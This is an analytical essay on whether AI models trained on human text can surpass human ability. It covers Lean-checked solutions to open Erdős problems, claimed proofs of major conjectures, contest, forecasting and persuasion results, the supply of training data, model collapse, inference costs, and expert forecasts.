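The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom keeps in a catalogue. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of them into a test. Bloom picked these from the 652 still open in August 2026, choosing ones he considered both difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

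To score, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirms that the proof proves exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can use only mathematical software and a library of papers from 2022 or earlier, with no internet access.

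In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models tested solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts. It solved one of the five problems in all six attempts, for as little as $47, and another in only one of three attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, and another 172 attempts at other problems on the list failed.

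Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Two months earlier, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

The human score on this test is zero by design, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. The 17 solutions therefore don't show that a model is the better mathematician overall. People have solved many other problems, and it's hard to compare models with people on those because the answers are in the models' training text. Some problems also stay open because few people work on them. Edward Witten, a leading mathematical physicist, made this point about a different problem, which a model solved in October. He thought that if ten people like the researcher who laid the groundwork in the 1980s had worked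 on it, they would have solved it by the 1990s.

The Erdős results count against the information claim, that no learner can get more out of text than people already know. All 68 problems were still unsolved at the end of June 2026, and none of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by the end of October had a published knowledge cutoff later than that month. Lean confirmed the proofs, so text contained more mathematics than its writers had worked out from it.

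The cutoff date matters because claims like this have been wrong before. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

New results can also depend on unacknowledged human work. OpenAI published ten results by Astra in August 2026, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This makes the model's own contribution smaller than it first seemed, though the theorems are no less new, since human mathematicians build on recent papers too.

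### What outsiders have confirmed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release contains roughly one family of results for every 11 problems. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where earlier methods could not exclude them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

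Outsiders could check only part of this quickly. At release, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). It also revised 14 others. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results with Lean proofs are therefore much better established than the rest.

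People still need to check even a Lean proof. The checking program establishes that the code proves the formal statement, but a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the paper may contain a different proof that nobody has fully checked.

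An academic who was working on a rival Navier–Stokes proof with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, OpenAI's proof would be weaker evidence against the information claim than the Erdős results are.

In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. This is half of another problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its million lines of Lean matched the problem. They had not fully understood the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Witten expects the other half to take much longer,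 because the model could build on existing work for the first half and he knows of nothing similar for the second.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Before the proof, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

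Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the group that maintains its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument. Checkers written in different languages are unlikely to share a bug. Alpöge also claims to have proved a much broader version of the hypothesis, but the two groups certified only the original.

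Alpöge spent months steering this proof towards a promising approach, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result shows that a mathematician with a model can do what no mathematician had done alone, but it is unclear how much of this the model could have done by itself. OpenAI's October results are better evidence about models working alone, because most came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But outsiders have checked fewer of them, and OpenAI has not published the prompts.

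Together, the proofs are strong evidence that models can now find some proofs that the best living specialists could not. They don't show that models are better at other parts of mathematics, such as choosing problems and explaining solutions.

### Programming contests and forecasting

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), student teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 in the same time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no team solved. A judging program runs each submission on hidden test cases, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The contestants were among the world's best student programmers, but they weren't professionals, and each team shared one computer.

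Forecasting is a useful contrast because the answers are clear but arrive only after a delay. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training text. It uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081, better than the best model's 0.101.

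An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to the public, but chance strongly affects who finishes first in a single tournament. A lead over superforecasters on hundreds of shared questions would be stronger evidence.

### Persuasion

No program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind, so researchers have to test it on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The experiments are unusually good evidence about the most persuasive people, because the researchers worked hard to find and motivate strong human opponents for the AI.

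In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with either a person or a model that tried to persuade them, without being told which. Afterwards, they rated the proposal again. The researchers compared each group's change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

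The weakest opponents were ordinary online workers. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations and hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The best persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

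| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a follow-up in which 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They may have improved slightly, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's ability, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's average.

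The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

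On this task, models exceed the best people tested because they write faster and write more, but their individual messages are only as persuasive as those people's. This is a real advantage for a user who wants to win an argument by text, but it gives little reason to think that models understand people better than a champion debater does. The setting also favored the AI, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger.

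In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The AI's advantage in donations had also disappeared.

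### Research, long projects and unfamiliar games

Models did worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge other answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents failed at work that these authors had done well enough to write up.

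OpenAI's figures also suggest that models need help with long tasks. In September 2026, the company said it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. It also doesn't measure how much help people gave, which could range from a one-line correction to a new plan.

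Some of the disagreement about what models can do comes from differences in the software used to run them. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People have solved every game. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what stays in the model's context during a long game.

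Whether Astra trails people on this test therefore depends on what counts as the model. The higher score is better for judging what a complete product can do, and the lower one for comparing models under equal conditions, which is how the foundation uses it. People bring their own memory to a game and don't have to work with one that someone else designed.

In mathematics, the models' clearest weakness may be explaining their proofs. Mathematicians at a meeting in London in October complained that AI companies had published papers that people can hardly read. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects distilling its ideas to take years, according to Torres. The length of a Lean proof isn't a fair measure of how well a model explains its work. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, the ordinary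 proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because nobody had yet written one deep earlier theorem in Lean. But the physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof had an ordinary version and still couldn't fully follow it.

These complaints show that a model can find a proof that specialists missed without being able, or at least without being asked, to make them understand it. But nobody has run a controlled comparison in which readers rate explanations of the same theorem by a model and by an excellent human writer without knowing which is which. The best human explanations also often come years after a discovery, so it is unfair to compare a model's first draft with them.

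### Does an automatic check explain the pattern?

Many people explain results like these by saying that models surpass people on tasks where a computer can check success and fall behind on other tasks. The table compares the cases by whether a computer can check success.

| Task | Best human result | Model result | Who checked it | Automatic check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2025 | 42 of 42 points | 35 of 42 (OpenAI) | Three former medallists | No |
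| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Not measured | About 98% | Epoch AI | Yes |
| 68 open Erdős problems | None by August 2026 | 2 within the budget, 5 with more attempts | Epoch AI | Yes |
| ICPC, 2025 | 11 of 12 problems | 12 of 12 (OpenAI) | Contest judging program | Yes |
| Forecasting, October 2025 | Brier score 0.081 | Brier score 0.101 | Forecasting Research Institute | Yes, after the event |
| Persuasion by text | 9.7 points | About 4 points more | Hackenburg and colleagues | No |
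| Two machine-learning papers | Completed by their authors | Both rejected | The same authors | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Every game solved | 62.7% or 99.9% | ARC Prize Foundation | Yes |

There is good reason to expect such a pattern, because an automatic check can provide the reward in reinforcement learning and also helps when someone uses the finished model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of writing at least one, and a proof checker will find it. Without a checker, the same model would be of little use, because a mathematician would have to read through the 500 attempts to find about five valid proofs.

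Persuasion is the main exception. It has no automatic check, yet models beat every human group in the experiments. One possible reason is that saying more helps persuade people, and models can write a lot with almost no effort. Another is that RL from human ratings may already have trained models to write things that people find convincing, although the experiments didn't test this.

Models also don't always exceed the best people on tasks where answers can be checked reliably. Lean can check a solution to any of the 68 Erdős problems, but 51 were still unsolved at the end of October. ARC-AGI-3 is scored automatically, but Astra was well behind people when it used the standard software. In forecasting, the check is exact but slow, so a model gets far less practice than in programming. A check seems to help most when it is fast and the model sometimes succeeds.

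The pattern may also come partly from how researchers measure ability. Showing that a model wrote a better novel or gave wiser advice than any living person would take a large study with human judges, and critics would dispute the result. Checking a proof in Lean settles the matter in a day. We should therefore expect the undisputed victories to come from tasks with checkable answers, even if models were equally good at everything. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which is plausible, though nobody has compared models with the best wedding planners.

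The set of checkable tasks is also growing. Before AI, writing a page of an undergraduate textbook in a form that a computer could check took about 40 hours, according to Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long, he estimates that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken

166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work.

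OpenAI's model needed 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and Hansen's team found a mismatch, so the code may not be a translation of the paper. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, models have made it practical to check proofs that nobody would have paid people to formalize. Nothing similar has happened for essays or research plans, where it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

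### Results for models trained only to predict text

All the leading models in these comparisons had reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their better results can't refute the claim that models trained only to imitate human text are limited to human-level intelligence. Their failures at research are also poor evidence for that claim, because they failed even with the further training.

Base models have done best on breadth of knowledge. MMLU, a 2020 test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Online workers scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that specialists would score about 89.8%, each in their own subject. The base model of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 87.1%, slightly below the estimate for specialists. No one is a specialist in all 57 subjects, so the model very probably knew more of the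 answers than any single person would. However, many of the questions come from public sources that its training text may have included.

RL doesn't seem to matter much for this kind of test. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RL from human ratings. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%, so almost all of GPT-4's exam knowledge came from predicting text. RL in 2023 mostly taught models to be helpful in conversation, so the result is weak evidence about the later kind that rewards correct proofs.

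Breadth alone doesn't refute the imitation-only claim, but the Erdős problems would make a good test of it. Researchers could give a base model thousands of attempts at each problem and use Lean to identify any valid proofs. They wouldn't train the model on the results, so the checking wouldn't change what it could produce. A valid proof within a feasible number of attempts would show that imitation alone can reach mathematics that no person had found, as long as the pretraining text contained no reasoning written by models trained with RL.

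## Would progress slow beyond the human level even without a ceiling?

Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) have found proofs that the best mathematicians missed, so human text has not set a hard limit in mathematics. There could still be a soft cap, where progress becomes slower and more expensive once a model has learned most of what people know.

### Copying and discovering

A commenter in an online debate about AI argued that copying an ability is much easier than discovering it. Many 12-year-olds can learn calculus, but very few people could have invented it. Language models get much of their knowledge easily because people have already examined the world and written down what they found. To go further, the commenter said, a model has to examine the world itself, and it learns far less from each observation than from each page of text. The commenter expected AI to surpass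 people eventually, but without a sudden leap.

The essay *On the future of language models* makes a similar case about base models. It argues that progress on abilities a model acquires by emulating people, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice, is likely to slow near the best human performance. For these abilities, it disputes the common argument that a system that approaches the human level quickly should pass it quickly too, because nothing is special about that level. It adds that further training, or software that organises a model's work into steps, could take a model past that point.

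Copying is clearly easier than discovery. AlphaStar made almost no progress at StarCraft without human games to copy. But a model may run out of human knowledge to copy in one subject years before another, so any slowdown would be spread out and might not be visible in an overall measure. Human-written text also contains material for discoveries that nobody has made yet, as the solutions to open Erdős problems showed.

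The cost of discovery depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra solved one mathematical problem for as little as $47, because a computer could check the proof. By contrast, Toby Ord suggests that an AI learning by trial and error to run a profitable café might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Even where discovery is expensive, progress slows only if the cost grows faster than the effort that goes into it. Suppose that each step beyond the human level takes r times as much research as the step before, and that each step also multiplies the research done per year by g, because better AI does more of it. If the first step takes time T, the step that comes n steps later takes

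T × (r/g)^n

With r = 2 and g = 1.5, the eleventh step takes about 18 times as long as the first. If g is 2 instead, every step takes the same time, and if g is 2.5, the eleventh step takes about a tenth as long as the first. Nobody knows the actual values of r and g. Another forum commenter expected data beyond the top human level to cost more, but thought the slowdown would be small because AI would be speeding up the growth of data and computing power at about the same time.

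The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Each person starts from nothing and has only a few decades to learn and discover, whereas developers can add a model's discoveries to the next model's training data. Humanity as a whole also passes on what it learns, and it has not stopped at the level of any past generation.

### How much human text is left

Models will become harder to improve once developers run out of human text to train them on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, or 20 times as much as Llama 3 trained on, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

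The calculation, in the full paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, since revised), starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Multiplying these gives about 440 trillion tokens, and the researchers' estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion. They judge that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough for training. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they count as equivalent to having three to five times as much. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion and counting it three times, for instance, gives 306 trillion.

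Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, they would grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how much extra text developers use to train small models that are cheaper to run. If they use five times the usual amount, the stock would last until 2027. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* said that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. Developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily tell how close they are to running out.

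In 2022, the same researchers wrongly forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later after others found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections, and that repeating text during training does little harm. Their newer estimate also leaves out private messages, images and video. Epoch AI roughly estimates that images, video and audio could enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more, if training on them improves useful abilities as much as text does.

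Once developers have used all the available text, they can still train larger models on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring the same gains as up to 100 times as much computing power. Progress would then level off because the part of the loss that comes from limited data stops shrinking. That plateau has no fixed connection to the human level, since it would come later if people of the same ability had published ten times as much.

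Buying new text would add little to the total supply. According to Fortune (2024), the researchers think paying millions of people to write it is unlikely to be economical. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested in a comment on Econlib that a company with a billion dollars could pay graduate students $20 an hour to write a thousand good words. If each thousand words took an hour, a billion dollars would buy 50 billion words, or about 62 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of Llama 3's training text. Bought text could still help in a subject where good text is scarce.

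### What GPT-4.5 showed about pretraining

Many people cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, as evidence that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. It used about ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. OpenAI presented it as a product of scaling up learning from text, separately from its reasoning models, so it is closer than most later models to a test of pretraining alone, although OpenAI also trained it to be a helpful assistant.

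The doubts began before the release. In November 2024, after reports that the model had disappointed OpenAI, the economist Scott Sumner compared it on Econlib to someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks. Reading 100 more, he argued, would probably not even double what that person knew. Gwern answered that returns to data had diminished from the start and that developers had accounted for this in their forecasts. The new question was whether returns had become worse than forecast.

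Ord thinks the curve did bend. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that no one would have expected OpenAI to treat GPT-4's successor the way it treated GPT-4.5. OpenAI launched the model quietly, said it was not a frontier model, and soon announced plans to withdraw it. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) also pointed to diminishing returns, along with enormous costs and a shortage of good data. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Big Technology that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

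The test scores support Chen's view. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how scores rise with pretraining. Meta released all eight within eight months, so its methods had little time to change. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting trend. Epoch AI similarly found that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a science test. Recent models had gained about 14% on that test for each tenfold increase in computing power. Neither comparison fully separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of improvements in later training.

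The blog post attributes the disappointment mostly to what people compared GPT-4.5 with. Improved models had been coming out for the two years since GPT-4, and on some tests GPT-4.5 lost to o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same kind of RL, but Epoch AI explains that this takes a lot of experimentation and carefully designed data, especially with a large new model, and that competition left OpenAI short of time. OpenAI therefore put its effort into a smaller model.

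Both sides may be partly right. One participant in a forum debate about GPT-4.5 imagined a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its predictions would keep improving at the expected rate, but it would gain little useful ability. Adding more web comments may have had a similar effect on a model already trained on most of the useful text.

Even if GPT-4.5 showed diminishing returns, it is poor evidence that progress slows at the limits of human knowledge. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a rough conversion puts domain experts at 145, so any slowdown occurred below the level of the specialists whose work was in the training text.

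### Training on text that models wrote

Models can produce almost any amount of text. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Whether such text helps depends on its quality, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in remarks Fortune reported that year.

Suppose a model solves 5% of a certain kind of problem. A copy trained on all its answers would learn to be right about 5% of the time. If a program checks the answers first and discards the wrong ones, the copy learns only from correct ones. The check adds information the model didn't have, namely which of its attempts worked. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers into trillions of tokens of practice.

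Without a way to check its output, a model can produce only what it has already learned to produce, so other abilities may stay out of reach. Another model can check the output, but it will miss some errors. Unchecked output can still help train a new model, for example by restating a rare fact in several forms so that the new model learns it more reliably.

Language models get worse when model output replaces human text over several rounds of training. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), where each model learned from the output of the one before. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

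When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). The next model then cannot learn it from those sentences. Choosing only the most probable outputs removes scattered errors but also loses more of the rare material.

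Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse doesn't happen if developers add the new text to the old text instead of replacing it. In a simple linear model, if one round of training gives an average error of E, replacing the data each time gives an error of nE after n rounds. Adding to it gives at most

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64E

however many rounds follow. Developers keep their old text, so a complete collapse is unlikely. The bound only shows that the error stays limited, though, and an unchecked supply of synthetic text could still leave a model no better than before.

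### Paying for ability at every use

Extra training is paid for once, but longer thinking is paid for every time someone uses the model. On 80,000 Hours, Ord gives the example of a model two GPT generations beyond GPT-4. Each generation usually takes 100 times as much training computation as the last, so this model would take 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. He calculates that if developers reached the same ability through longer thinking instead, every use would cost 10,000 times as much, so an hour of work that would have cost $1 would cost $10,000.

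This fits the estimate that matching one generation of pretraining takes about 1,000 times as much computation per answer. The extra pretraining would have produced a model about ten times larger, which would need about ten times as much computation per answer. Matching the larger model therefore takes about 100 times as much computation per answer as running it would, or about 10,000 times as much for two generations.

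A model as good as an excellent engineer would change very little at first if it cost $10,000 an hour. Long thinking can make a model expensive to run. According to Ord, an early version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

However, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, work that costs $10,000 an hour would cost about $100 an hour after two to three years, and about $1 after four to six. The paper also confirms part of Ord's point, because much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) criticizes Ord both for underestimating how quickly costs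 fall and for having little data on how RL scales.

The cost of using frontier models may not be rising relative to the cost of human labor. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, compared the two on METR's tasks and found that the ratio of model cost to human cost at each new model's 50% time horizon had not increased. Even when Redwood limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

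Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why total spending can be misleading. If running a model costs $2 for a task that would cost $100 in wages, and running its successor costs $20 for a task that would cost $1,000, spending has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs one-fiftieth as much as a person. Longer thinking could make AI uncompetitive only if it raises the AI's cost relative to that of a person doing the same task.

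This is the better measure for Ord's question, because businesses compare the cost of AI with wages. But it mostly covers software tasks with clear instructions, and discoveries beyond human knowledge have no human price to compare with. On present evidence, the cost of longer thinking is more likely to delay the wide use of new abilities by a few years than to stop progress.

### Speed, copies and breadth

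If models stayed at the level of a very good researcher, a thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do as much work in a year as 10,000 researchers. *On the future of language models* therefore argues that AI could transform society even if its performance on each task stayed at the human level. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

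Ten thousand researchers' worth of work does not produce results 10,000 times as fast, because some work has to wait for experiments. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting that AI can't shorten, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If everything except waiting goes ten times as fast (s = 10), a project that is 10% waiting finishes about five times as fast, and one that is half waiting finishes less than twice as fast. Mathematics needs almost no waiting, while a drug trial is mostly waiting. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, which would make a thousand of them less useful than a thousand people with different training.

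Breadth of knowledge can lead to discoveries that speed alone would not. Ord notes that an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Few people know both specialities in any distant pair well, but a model can draw on knowledge of every speciality.

The same advantages apply to research on AI itself, where software experiments are quicker than drug trials but still need scarce computing power. If AI does more of this research, g in the formula above rises, and higher costs need not slow progress. Ord accepts that this could happen but thinks it probably won't cause an explosion, because progress also depends on choosing good questions and inventing new concepts, which he thinks models have not yet shown they can do. Another sceptical argument is that AI research cannot replace practice. A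 system that became highly intelligent in a data centre would still lack experience of managing a company or treating patients, and AI companies have little data it could learn these skills from.

### What forecasters expect, and why

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects no slowdown at the human level. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI matches the best human programmers and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. The group's view would be wrong if AI research became harder faster than AI sped it up.

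The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much slower path. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast doesn't assume a ceiling from human text. It also gives little information about the pace of progress beyond the human level, because a system could meet the definition without surpassing the best specialist in any field. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

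Ord's own forecast, from July 2026, for AI that could at least double the pace of science has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from about three years away to more than 100. One of his reasons is that a year's new books and papers add little to the human text models have already been trained on. He also expects spending on chips to grow more slowly, and doubts that RL will work as well where no one can check the answers quickly.

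Yann LeCun is more pessimistic about language models but less pessimistic about AI in general. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting in the physical world. This version of the information claim puts the limit below the human level. He also blames the design of language models and works on systems that learn to predict the physical world and plan within it.

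David Silver's argument depends most directly on the idea that human data limits AI, which is why his company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to do without such data. Yet he expects AI to surpass people, so his view implies a slowdown only for developers who keep relying on human text. The leading developers already use RL heavily, so they disagree with him mainly over whether to start from human text. If text only provides a head start, their models should keep improving past the human level, and Silver's approach would have to catch up before it could show an advantage.
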